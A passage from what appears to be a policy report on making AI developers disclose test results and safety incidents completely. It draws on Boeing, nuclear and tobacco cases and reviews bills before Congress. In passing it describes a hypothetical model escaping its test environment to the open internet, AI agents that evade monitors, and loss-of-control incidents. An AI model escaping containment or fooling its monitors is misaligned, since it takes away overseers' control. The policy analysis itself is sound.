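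The Treximet case shows why a regulator might want to control presentation as well as content, since the company had technically told readers everything. But someone has to judge whether each advertisement is balanced. The FDA sent only three letters about banners in the period the study covered, the first in 1998, which suggests that it rarely did so. The rule also applies only to advertisements, not to a company's private conversations with officials.

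### What Boeing's pilots told the regulator

Boeing's briefing on the 737 MAX was accurate when the company gave it but became misleading later. The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and they made its nose pitch up in a certain sharp turn at high speed. Boeing fixed this with MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down.

Two groups at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assessed the plane. One decided whether it was airworthy. The other, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much extra training pilots of the older 737 would need. Boeing wanted the second group to accept a few hours of training on a computer or tablet instead of sessions in a full flight simulator. It estimated that simulator training would cost the company $243.6 million.

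The US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* of January 2021 describes what two of Boeing's technical pilots knew and what the training group was told, in a statement of facts that Boeing admitted was true.

| Date | What people at Boeing knew | What the training group heard |
|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | MCAS can act only in a sharp, high-speed turn | The same, in a briefing |
| After June 2015 | Engineers extend MCAS to almost all speeds, and Boeing tells the FAA's airworthiness staff | Nothing |
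| 15 November 2016 | One technical pilot notices MCAS acting at low speed in a simulator and tells the other | Nothing, although one of the group's staff soon asks him about the simulator flight |
| 22 November 2016 | Both pilots know about the change | A request to delete MCAS from the group's report, because it's "outside normal operating envelope" |
| 17 January 2017 | Both pilots know about the change | A reminder to delete MCAS |

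In August 2016, the group provisionally agreed to the cheaper training. Its final report, published in July 2017, didn't mention MCAS, and neither did the airlines' manuals or training materials.

On the day of the simulator flight, the first pilot wrote to the second that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The second replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told the two of them. He was right about the 2015 briefing, but after the simulator flight both pilots knew that the training group was relying on outdated information, and it was their job to correct it. A lawyer who checked only whether the original briefing was accurate would have found nothing wrong.

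Boeing had told the FAA about the change, but only the airworthiness group. This looks like selective disclosure within a single agency, and it may have begun without anyone planning it. The Justice Department counted the disclosure to the airworthiness group in Boeing's favour when it decided that the company didn't need an independent monitor.

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed the following March, killing 157. MCAS had activated on both flights. The training group learned how widely MCAS could act only after the first crash. Even then, the second pilot had Boeing give the group a presentation saying that the two sides had "discussed and agreed on" removing MCAS from the report. The group had agreed, but the presentation left out that the pilots had let it do so on the basis of false information.

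An honest briefing might not have prevented the crashes, because MCAS relied on a single sensor and better training wouldn't have changed that design. But pilots would have had a better chance of recognising what the plane was doing if their manuals had mentioned the system.

Boeing's admissions do not establish either pilot's guilt. Deccan Herald reported that lawyers for Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot, said he had not misled regulators. A jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.

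### How the Boeing case ended

The Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, which covers conspiring to obstruct an agency's work by dishonest means. This let prosecutors rely on "misleading statements, half-truths, and omissions", which are hard to prosecute under the ordinary law against false statements to officials. The charge requires at least two conspirators, so it wouldn't cover an executive who misled an agency alone.

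No jury decided the case against Boeing. In 2021 prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company paid more than $2.5 billion, mostly to its airline customers, and improved its compliance programme. In May 2024 prosecutors concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company then agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December 2024.

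By May 2025 the Justice Department, under a new administration, no longer wanted a guilty plea. It agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid a $243.6 million fine, added $444.5 million to a fund for the victims' families and spent $455 million on compliance, safety and quality, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). O'Connor dismissed the charge that November. He said the deal failed to secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe, but that he had no authority to reject it.

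WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) reported that prosecutors had argued a jury might acquit Boeing entirely. Forkner's acquittal shows that the risk was real. Dozens of the victims' families appealed, while Boeing's lawyer said more than 60 others supported the deal. An appeals court ruled against the families in March 2026 and refused to rehear the case in May, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

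Boeing admitted the facts and paid a lot of money, but it was never convicted. A criminal case that lasts more than five years is also a poor way to correct a briefing. Regulators needed the correct information before airlines started flying the plane in 2017.

### The duty to disclose safety-critical information

Congress acted sooner, passing the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Section 105 added a disclosure duty to the main statute on aircraft certificates, as the amendment notes at CounselStack record. It requires a company that wants to certify a large passenger plane to tell the FAA about "safety critical information", which includes:

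- the design, purpose and possible failures of any system that can change the plane's flight path without a command from the pilots;
- any failure that the company expects to have hazardous or catastrophic results;
- any handling problem that the plane would have without software to correct it.

MCAS fits the first and third descriptions almost exactly. The company must also report new information and design changes that would materially alter what it has already told the FAA. This part of the law best addresses what happened at Boeing, because it requires a company to update even an accurate briefing if the facts change.

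A company could perhaps still satisfy the duty by telling one part of the FAA and not another. But the act also requires flight manuals to describe these automatic systems and explain what the crew should do if one malfunctions, so pilots would learn about a system like MCAS even if the FAA group that sets their training didn't.

A company that knowingly breaks the rule can be fined up to $1 million per violation. That is less than half a percent of what Boeing expected to save by avoiding simulator training, so the fine alone is unlikely to deter a large manufacturer unless the FAA counts many violations. The act also requires the FAA to revoke the airline pilot's licence of anyone who knowingly makes a false statement about this information for a manufacturer, which might worry a technical pilot more than a fine on his employer.

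### Complete and accurate information about nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had a broader rule, 10 CFR 50.9, since 1987. The first half of the rule, in NRC's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987), requires the information a nuclear company gives the commission and the records it must keep to be "complete and accurate in all material respects".

The word "complete" means the rule also covers half-truths, such as a report of 200 clean safety inspections that leaves out two bad ones. This half of the rule also has no wording about intent, so an honest mistake can violate it.

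The second half requires companies to volunteer information. A company that identifies something as having "a significant implication for public health and safety" must tell the NRC within two working days, unless another rule already requires it to report. This covers pure omissions, unlike most of the laws against misleading statements.

But a company breaks this half of the rule only if it has itself identified the information as significant. The limit protects an engineer who honestly misses the importance of a strange reading. It also rewards a company for leaving the reading unexamined, much as California's 15-day deadline for reporting AI incidents rewards a developer for not discovering them. According to eCFR's *Completeness and accuracy of information*, a similar NRC rule for other kinds of nuclear licence was still in force in August 2026.

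The duty hasn't always worked. In 2001 the NRC was worried about cracks in reactor lids and wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down for an inspection. The plant's operator, a subsidiary of FirstEnergy, persuaded the NRC to wait, partly by describing earlier inspections as more thorough than they had been. Deposits of boric acid had blocked the inspectors' view of part of the lid. When workers examined the lid in March 2002, they found that acid had eaten a large hole in the thick steel, leaving a lining less than a centimetre thick to hold back the cooling water.

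In 2005 the NRC proposed a record fine of $5.45 million. About $5 million was for running the reactor with a leak, and only a small part was for inaccurate and incomplete information. The next year the operator admitted that employees had knowingly misled the commission, and it paid $28 million to avoid prosecution. The rule let the NRC punish the company for its inaccurate account, but the truth came out through the repair work.

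### ExxonMobil's forecasts

Oil companies didn't have to submit their climate research to a regulator, so the evidence about them comes from archives, leaks and journal articles. *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (2023), by Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes, compares the forecasts of global warming that the company's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with the warming that followed.

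Between 63% and 83% of the forecasts were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. On average, the scientists expected the world to warm by 0.20°C per decade, with an uncertainty of 0.04°C. Their forecasts were at least as good as those of independent scientists at the time. The scientists also correctly predicted that man-made warming would first be detectable around 2000.

The company's leaders said very different things in public. In 1999 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that forecasts of future climate rested on "completely unproven climate models" or sheer speculation. An earlier study by Supran and Oreskes (2017) suggests that his remark was part of a pattern. About 80% of the internal documents that took a position acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by people, compared with 12% of the company's paid editorials in newspapers.

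ExxonMobil said in response to the 2023 study that people who talk about what "Exxon knew" have reached the wrong conclusions. It has said that its critics present well-intentioned internal debates as a disinformation campaign. It also pointed out that in 2019 it won a fraud case brought by New York's attorney general. But that case was about how the company accounted for the future cost of climate regulation, so the judge didn't decide whether its statements about climate science were misleading.

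A better defence is that the company didn't keep all of these forecasts secret, since its scientists published some of them in journals. There was also real uncertainty in the 1980s, and a forecast that proved accurate may not have looked reliable at the time. Neither point fully explains Raymond's remark. He could have said that the models were uncertain, but he called them unproven without mentioning that his own company's scientists had reached similar results.

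No later rule would have required the company to publish those results. The Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule on disclosing climate risks to investors in 2024, but stopped defending it in court in 2025.

### Tobacco and energy in the California Report

The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) drew warnings for AI from tobacco and energy companies that knew more about the harm their products caused than they told the public. It concluded that governments should use companies' expertise but also have independent ways to verify their safety claims. Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned the report from a group of academics after he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, and it influenced SB 53.

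Tobacco is a particularly clear case because the companies' files eventually became public. In 1963 a lawyer at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote that the company was in the business of selling nicotine, "an addictive drug". In 1994 the chief executives of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told a congressional committee under oath that they believed nicotine wasn't addictive. None was charged with perjury. Lawsuits by the states later led to the publication of millions of internal documents.

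These examples support the report's claim that companies can mislead the public for decades when outsiders can't check what they say. They are weaker evidence of how likely AI companies are to do the same, because the report covers two industries in which the worst suspicions proved correct. A fair sample would also include industries that kept quiet about their research and turned out to have nothing alarming to hide. Those industries are harder to study, because few people sue such companies or search through their files.

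### Where the comparison with AI weakens

Regulators of medicines, aircraft and nuclear power can withhold approval. The FAA certifies a plane only when it finds that the plane is properly designed and meets minimum standards, and it can require the company to carry out tests, according to the statute published by GovInfo. A manufacturer therefore has a strong reason to answer the FAA's questions. No American agency licenses frontier models, and California's SB 53 provides for fines but gives the state no power to block a release. The European Commission comes closer, since it can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

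A regulator's power to grant or refuse permission also gives companies a reason to mislead it. Boeing's pilots misled the FAA to get a decision they wanted, whereas a company that needs no permission has less to gain from deceiving an official. The FDA reduces this risk by demanding the data from a company's trials and reanalysing them.

Regulators in older industries mostly agree with the companies about what to measure. Researchers count deaths in a drug trial, and engineers can calculate how much steel a reactor lid needs. In AI, people still disagree about what counts as a loss of control, as they did over OpenAI's 80 cases. A duty to be complete "in all material respects" is harder to enforce when nobody has settled which results are material.

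The FDA's letters exist only because its own experts study each application and write down what's wrong with it. Most AI regulators would need to hire such experts before they had any letters to publish. But a regulator with its own experts can still depend on the company for information. The NRC has said that its decisions on construction permits and operating licences rest largely on its staff's review of information from the applicant.

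AI currently resembles oil and tobacco more than medicines in that it has no licensing regulator. Unlike oil and tobacco executives, AI executives often warn the public about their own products, so a rule for AI would also have to deal with exaggeration. AI products also change faster than drugs. A rejection letter published two years late can still help somebody decide whether to take the drug, but an AI developer would probably have replaced its model several times by then.

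## Which disclosure requirements would limit distortion?

Developers would find it much harder to mislead an audience if they had to list every relevant test, keep a record of each briefing and correct earlier statements when the facts changed. These requirements are fairly cheap to comply with, and each gives listeners something to check. Four others could help, but they are harder to enforce or have less evidence behind them. The main proposals in Congress include parts of several of these ideas, but none would clearly apply to spoken briefings, and the most detailed one might displace a Californian ban that could apply to them.

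### A list of every test

A list of tests would let a listener notice when a developer had shown her only its best results. A rule could read:

> For each severe risk, list every evaluation you planned or ran in the past year on this model or an earlier version of it, including those you stopped or consider invalid. For each evaluation, give the model version, time limit, tools, number of attempts and whether the safeguards were on.

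The rule needs the word "planned" because a developer could otherwise abandon a test after a few bad results and say it never ran the test. It needs the conditions because "containment test" could mean either the 200 standard runs or the 50 extended runs in the earlier example.

Medicine provides the best evidence. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Before 2000, the treatment significantly improved the main outcome in 17 of 30 trials (57%). After 2000, when researchers registered their trials and main outcomes in advance, it did so in only 2 of 25 (8%). Registration probably doesn't explain the whole fall, since ordinary care had also improved, leaving new treatments less room to help. But the size of the fall suggests that some of the earlier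 successes came from choosing the main outcome after seeing the results.

A list also needs enforcement. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose sponsors were legally required to post results on the American registry. The sponsors posted results on time for only 41% of the trials and had posted none for 36%.

Listing the tests would take little staff time. If a developer ran 400 formal tests on a model and each entry took 15 minutes, the list would take 100 hours. Deciding what counts as a test is harder, because engineers try things informally all day and a developer could call a test with an alarming result "debugging". The list could include any test that somebody cited when deciding whether to release, restrict or change the model. Having to list tests might also discourage developers from running ones that could produce alarming results, so a regulator may need to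 require some of them.

### Complete statements, corrected on time

A developer could list every test and still describe the results misleadingly. To prevent this, a law could require briefings to be complete and accurate, a standard American nuclear companies already have to meet for the information they provide. For example, it could require a briefing to include any fact whose omission would mislead a reasonable listener, if the developer knows it or would have learned it by asking the people who ran the tests. A company then couldn't protect itself by sending an executive who had seen only the talking points.

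The experiments on paltering support a rule that covers half-truths, since true but misleading answers deceived people about as well as lies. It is less clear whether a duty of completeness changes what companies say, because the operator of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant had such a duty and still misled its regulator.

The main drawback is that nervous lawyers may add every qualification they can think of. A committee with only an hour to read the briefing won't find two escapes reported on page 140, so the rule should require the developer to put the facts that count most against its conclusion on the first page.

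A complete briefing can also go out of date, as Boeing's account of its flight software did. A correction rule could require the developer to tell every recipient of a briefing, within five working days, about any new fact that would have materially changed it. The deadline should run from the day an employee has enough evidence to reasonably believe the new fact, so that a company can't gain time by postponing its conclusion.

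In July, for example, OpenAI announced that the attack on Hugging Face was "unprecedented." In August, it discovered the June break-in at the Australian health portal. If that break-in was material, this requirement would have given OpenAI a few days to tell the officials it had briefed.

Companies may resist correcting themselves because it looks like an admission of guilt. A bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran would make corrections more routine. Developers would file a first report on a dangerous incident within seven days and add to it as they learned more, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Because the law would provide for updates, people would have little reason to treat one as a scandal.

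### One set of facts and a record of who heard it

Since 2000, the SEC's Regulation FD has restricted selective disclosure by public companies. A company that deliberately gives important information to market professionals, or to shareholders likely to trade on it, must publish that information at the same time. The rule has applied to Anthropic since it listed its shares, but it doesn't cover what the company tells congressional staff.

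AI developers couldn't publish everything, since some details would help attackers, but they could brief every audience from a single numbered set of facts. The versions for different audiences would differ only in their redactions, and developers would label each redaction with the kind of information removed and which officials had seen it. For example, a staffer who read "paragraph 12, containment failure, shared with the National Security Agency" would know which agency to ask about the failure without learning how the model escaped.

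The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers to mark and justify their redactions and send an unredacted copy to a new official in the Commerce Department. California's SB 53 also requires developers to explain their redactions, but doesn't require them to send the state an unredacted copy. Marking a redaction can sometimes reveal too much, for instance if a heading on biological weapons appears in a developer's report for the first time. Officials might need the power to approve unmarked redactions in rare cases.

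A record of each briefing would help people compare what different audiences heard. When a company meets officials at the Federal Communications Commission to discuss a pending rule, it normally has to file a memo within two business days that lists everyone who attended and summarises the data and arguments it presented. An AI developer could do the same for its briefings to agencies and committees, and keep the slides, the speaking notes, a list of attendees, a note of who asked for the meeting, and the questions and answers. The committee would get a copy and could dispute it.

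Writing a memo of each briefing might take an employee an afternoon. The memo would also make a correction rule practical, because the company would know whom to tell, and it would help prosecutors prove what a speaker said. In the opinion article *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) criticises the FRONTIER Act on similar grounds, arguing that oversight begins too late without records made at the time. The evidence for the rule is mostly practical. A company writes its own memo and could describe the meeting too favourably, but sending a copy to attendees is a simple check on this.

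### Dissent and a signature

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, recommended against launching *Challenger* in cold weather. Their managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart the next day, killing its crew of seven. A presidential commission found that the officials who made the final decision hadn't known about the engineers' opposition.

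An AI briefing that gives only the company's conclusion can hide a disagreement. A rule could require the company to report any written objection to the briefing's conclusions from someone who ran or reviewed a test. The company would have to leave out the objector's name and use wording the objector accepts.

This is probably the riskiest of the seven requirements. Managers might tell their staff to raise objections only by phone, which would leave the company worse informed. Some employees object to everything, and one disaster is weak evidence because people forget the launches that went well after an engineer objected. It would make sense to try the rule first in confidential reports to regulators.

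The last requirement is that a senior officer certify the briefing. Since 2002, the chief executives and finance chiefs of American public companies have had to certify their financial reports, and wilfully certifying a false one is punishable by up to 20 years in prison. An AI company's officer could sign a statement that she had asked the testers whether any result would change the briefing and had included their answers, so she could no longer honestly say that nobody had mentioned the escapes.

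The evidence on certification is mixed. In 2002 the SEC ordered executives at nearly a thousand large companies to swear that their accounts were accurate. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found that investors didn't react differently to companies that certified on time and those that didn't. A 2012 paper claimed that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign at the top, but the journal retracted it in 2021 after other researchers found signs of fabricated data. A signature may be more useful after something goes wrong, because the officer who signed can't easily blame a colleague.

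### The "no evidence" sentence, rewritten

The developer in the example told a committee that "our testing found no evidence that the model leaves its test environment". Suppose it said this on 3 March and had to follow all seven rules a week later. Its new statement might read:

> In 200 runs with our standard settings, the model never left its test environment. In another 50 runs we gave it more time and extra software tools, and it reached the open internet twice. We did not plan or run any other containment tests on this model. Our network team blames a misconfigured connection for both escapes, but an engineer who ran the tests disagrees. We have removed one paragraph on how the model got out, but the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has seen it. This corrects our statement of 3 March, which left out the 50 longer runs. I asked the testing team whether any other result would change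 this account, and they knew of none.

| Requirement | What it changes |
|---|---|
| List of tests | The committee learns about the 50 longer runs and that there were no others |
| Completeness | The two escapes appear beside the 200 clean runs |
| Correction deadline | The company withdraws its earlier claim |
| One set of facts | The committee knows that a paragraph is missing and who has read it |
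| Record of the briefing | The committee can compare the statement with the one from 3 March |
| Internal disagreement | The company's explanation for the escapes no longer looks settled |
| Certification | A named officer has asked the testers |

The new statement takes less than a minute to read aloud. It is also less reassuring, which may be unfair if the network team is right. But the committee now has a reason to ask for the network logs.

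### Models that stay inside the company

These requirements would be particularly useful for models that outsiders can't test. California and New York require developers to summarize their assessments of the risks from using their models internally, but neither specifies which facts the summaries must include. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes 15 questions for developers to address this.

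A newer definition counts a model as internally deployed if its developer uses it for "privileged tasks", which shape the company's own research or infrastructure, such as writing the code that trains new models, producing training data and testing other models. Most earlier work counted only models that nobody outside the company could use. The newer definition seems better for judging the risk of accidents, because a model can damage its successor's training code whether or not customers can use it.

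The 15 questions fall into four groups, and each raises its own objections.

| Subject | What the developer would disclose | Main objection | Proposed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How far internal models exceed public ones, for example at hacking, and how much computing power they use | Rivals could learn the company's strategy, or speed up to keep pace | Tell regulators first; publish later or in less detail |
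| Use | Which tasks the models do, and whether they work alone for seconds, hours or days | Rivals could copy the company's methods, and a lot of autonomy may look alarming | Publish broad categories; give trusted outsiders the details |
| Safeguards | How the company monitors the models, and whether it has tried to get them to fool the monitors | Attackers, or the models themselves, could learn how to evade the safeguards | Publish a general description; share specifics through secure channels |
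| Governance | Who can use the models, which uses the company forbids and how it responds to incidents | The answers may reveal poor management | Let outsiders review the details in confidence |

Charnock and colleagues recognise that companies may not answer everything, so they would start with four questions:

1. Which worrying behaviours does the company look for, and what will it do if it sees them?
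2. How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
3. What safeguards are in place?
4. What share of changes to the system that trains its main models does a human expert review, and how?

The last question may be the most useful, because the answer is a number that outsiders can follow over time. If a company makes 10,000 changes a month and experts review 97% of them, 300 changes go in without expert review. The company would also have to describe how the reviews are done, since "review" could mean an hour's work or a quick glance.

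Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of the models changed significantly. A separate report would work better than a section in a system card, because a company might use a model in research for months without releasing anything. Charnock and colleagues also discuss a proposal to match the length of each report to how much has changed. A developer could then reaffirm its earlier safety argument after a quarter with little change and write a full report after a large increase in capability.

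Some of these disclosures are feasible, because companies have already volunteered similar facts. Anthropic disclosed that it set aside 24 hours to test Mythos Preview for dangerous behaviour before using it widely inside the company, and that its staff reported becoming about four times as productive with it. Outside scrutiny can also find real faults in internal safeguards. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

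Other parts of the proposal need more work. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose scores on two public tests of AI research and programming skill, but concede that the best models may soon do too well for the scores to mean much. They didn't study the cost to developers, though they expect most of it to come from making the first inventory of internal models. They also warn that a company required to publish its findings may examine itself less closely.

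Charnock and colleagues argue, perhaps too optimistically, that developers have only weak incentives to mislead in these reports, partly because regulators can later hold the written record against them. But a record deters a company only if someone can compare it with what happened inside the company, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to do so without access to the models.

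Legislators have begun to ask for similar facts. Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan have proposed letting federal evaluators request estimates of how much development work AI does without human review, and the methods behind those estimates. But Harrigan's office said that taking part in the evaluations would remain voluntary, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*. In October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

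### What the proposals in Congress would require

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed proposal. Its lead sponsors are Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported its introduction on 23 July. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*) and had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

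The bill improves on the state laws in several ways. A developer's report on a new model would have to include information on "each assessment" of catastrophic risk under its safety framework, and the results. That resembles a list of tests, but the bill doesn't require developers to disclose the conditions of each test. Its next paragraph also refers to "summaries", so a developer could argue for including less.

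The FRONTIER Act also defines a critical safety incident much more broadly than the state laws do. Under those laws, a developer that loses control of a model has to report it only if somebody gets hurt or the event qualifies in some other way. The bill has no such condition, so the agent in the earlier example that broke into a software company would probably trigger a report within 72 hours. The report would be confidential, but state attorneys general could ask to receive such reports too. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", so companies could still count their incidents differently.

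Its ban on misleading statements is narrower than California's. A developer may not knowingly make an inaccurate statement or "convey a false impression" in its report on a new model. This covers half-truths, but only in that report, so an executive could use the "no evidence" sentence in an interview, a hearing or a private meeting without breaking the rule.

The bill would also limit state laws. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, and names SB 53 and the New York and Illinois acts as targets. If courts read the clause that way, California could lose a ban that may cover spoken statements, and the federal replacement wouldn't cover them. State consumer-protection laws would survive because the bill preserves laws that apply to businesses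 in general.

Trahan may have recognised part of this problem. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a Politico report that she is reworking the bill to override only state laws that are less strict. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures about AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

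The proposal from Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford covers more ground, but fewer of its details are known. Developers would disclose the data their models collect, their safeguards for children and adults, and their measures against misuse and dangerous behaviour, according to WGMD's *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency*. They would update the disclosures when they released or substantially changed a model. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce the rules. The commission has long experience with misleading claims but much less with tests of whether a model can escape.

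Anthropic's draft would require developers to publish safety plans and reports on new models, and to tell the Commerce Department about major incidents. It draws on Californian law and would override some state rules on the same subjects, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The framework behind it applies to companies with very large models and either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. The research budget test would cover a rich start-up with few customers, which is exempt from most of the duties in the state laws.

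Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has published principles rather than a bill. They include "disclosure, oversight and consequences" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). According to Crowell & Moring, developers would have to promptly report serious failures, including loss of control over agents and failures of critical safeguards.

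| Proposal | Main disclosures | Status in early December 2026 | Would it cover spoken briefings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Systems Transparency Act (Coons, Britt, Schatz, Lankford) | Data, safeguards and measures against misuse | Introduced in September | Apparently not |
| FRONTIER Act | Risk assessments, incidents and internal use | In committee | No, its ban on misleading statements covers one written report |
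| Trahan's reworking | The same, plus more incidents and AI that builds AI | Still a draft | Unclear |
| Anthropic's draft | Safety plans, new models and major incidents | Shared privately with members of Congress | Apparently not |
| Cantwell's framework | Serious safety and security failures | Principles, not a bill | Too general to tell |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (Moran) | Dangerous abilities, security breaches and evasion of oversight | Introduced | No, it covers incident reports |

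None of these proposals is law, and bills that don't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump can veto what they pass. Advocacy groups will press for more than disclosure. In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen told senators that transparency would "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards.

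Congress could cover spoken briefings with a small change to the FRONTIER Act, extending its ban to any statement a developer makes to a federal agency, a member of Congress or their staff. Without waiting for that change, committees could refuse voluntary briefings unless the developer agrees to a written record and promises to correct mistakes.

### Objections and replies

Disclosure rules could make developers say less, because if every sentence can lead to a lawsuit, lawyers will delete the most informative ones. Companies predicted the same effect from Regulation FD. *Regulation FD and the Financial Information Environment* (Heflin, Subramanyam and Zhang, 2003) found that companies volunteered more forecasts to the public after the rule took effect. But *SEC Regulation Fair Disclosure, Information, and the Cost of Capital* (Gomes, Gorton and Madureira, 2007) found that small companies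 lost analyst coverage and paid more to raise money. Large AI developers would probably keep talking, since so many people want to hear from them, but lawmakers should be more careful with small ones.

The risk also depends on how the law treats mistakes. A good-faith exemption protects an executive whose honest early estimate turns out to be wrong. A required list of tests is harder to suppress than a voluntary blog post, because a company can't respond to a lawsuit by leaving the list out.

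**Officials would lose some informal warnings.** A rule on records would be harmful if it stopped an engineer who notices something frightening from phoning someone in government before she has prepared slides. To avoid this, the rule could apply only to briefings on behalf of the company, and let the company give an urgent warning first and write the memo afterwards. The rule would still discourage some candid remarks. An executive may tell an official privately that a rival's safeguards are poor, but not if the remark goes into a file. Officials would have to decide whether such remarks are worth more than a reliable account of what companies told them.

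**Some details would help attackers or rivals, but most would not.** A committee can learn that a model escaped in 2 of 50 runs without learning how. Charnock and colleagues distinguish the methods that shape a model's behaviour from the safeguards that catch its mistakes. A company can usually describe the methods without helping anyone get around them, but a precise account of its monitoring software might show an attacker what the software misses.

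They take competition more seriously. If a developer revealed that it had moved a large share of its computing power to internal research, rivals might hurry to do the same. In such cases they would have the developer give the figure only to regulators or to outsiders who have signed confidentiality agreements.

**Reports will become boilerplate.** Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure*, found that the typical company's annual report to American investors grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013, while becoming more repetitive and more like boilerplate. The AI laws that require a developer to "describe its approach" invite the same result. Developers would find it much harder to respond with boilerplate if asked how many times a model escaped and in how many runs. Requiring them to mark what has changed since the last report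 would also help.

### When admitting a conflict of interest backfires

Requiring executives to begin each briefing by admitting that their company would gain from a particular conclusion could increase distortion. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased.

In one experiment, students estimated the value of coins in jars that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other students, acting as advisers, could examine each jar closely and suggest a figure. When the advisers earned more for accurate estimates, their average suggestion was $16.48. When they earned more if the estimator guessed too high, it was $20.16 if the estimator didn't know about this incentive and $24.16 if the estimator did.

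Disclosing the conflict raised the advisers' suggestions by $4, but the estimators discounted the advice by less than that, so their estimates got worse. The advisers may have felt that it was fair to exaggerate once they had given a warning, or they may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected.

The result doesn't transfer directly to Congress. The participants were students guessing about coins, and they had no reputation to lose. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found that disclosure works better when advisers can avoid the conflict of interest altogether, because many of them then do. An AI company can't avoid its interest in selling its model. Legislators already know about that interest, so disclosing it again would tell them little. The coin experiment is therefore a reason to use committee time to examine test results the developer might have left out,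 so that legislators see more of the evidence themselves.

### Can the government make companies say it?

The First Amendment limits the American government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts are fairly lenient when a law makes a business give "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells. They are much stricter when a law makes a business express an opinion.

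In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court reviewed a California law that required large social media companies to report how they define and handle hate speech, extremism, misinformation and similar material. The state described this as transparency about a product. The court decided that the requirement would make companies take positions on controversial subjects, and told a lower court to block that part of the law. In February 2025, California agreed not to enforce it.

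*NetChoice v. Bonta*, which the same court decided a few weeks earlier, may be a more serious problem for AI rules. It concerned a California law that made online companies assess how their services might expose children to harmful material and say what they would do about it. The court held that this requirement, too, probably violated the First Amendment. An AI developer could argue that a rule requiring it to report on whether its model gives out dangerous information also makes it judge how harmful it is for people to read something.

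AI companies have started to bring such cases. In December 2025 xAI challenged a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, arguing that the law compelled speech and exposed trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued. That is a good sign for rules that require factual disclosures, though one early ruling doesn't settle whether courts will uphold them.

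Lawmakers can lower the legal risk by asking companies what happened rather than what they think about it. The number of runs, the settings and the number of escapes are facts about a product, so a list of tests should be among the safer requirements. A rule that made a developer explain why a risk is acceptable, or describe its employees' disagreements, would be easier to challenge in court. Completeness and correction rules resemble ordinary fraud law, because they apply to claims a company has already chosen to make. A committee that requires a written record of voluntary briefings isn't compelling speech, since the company can decline the meeting.

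## Who can check what a developer says?

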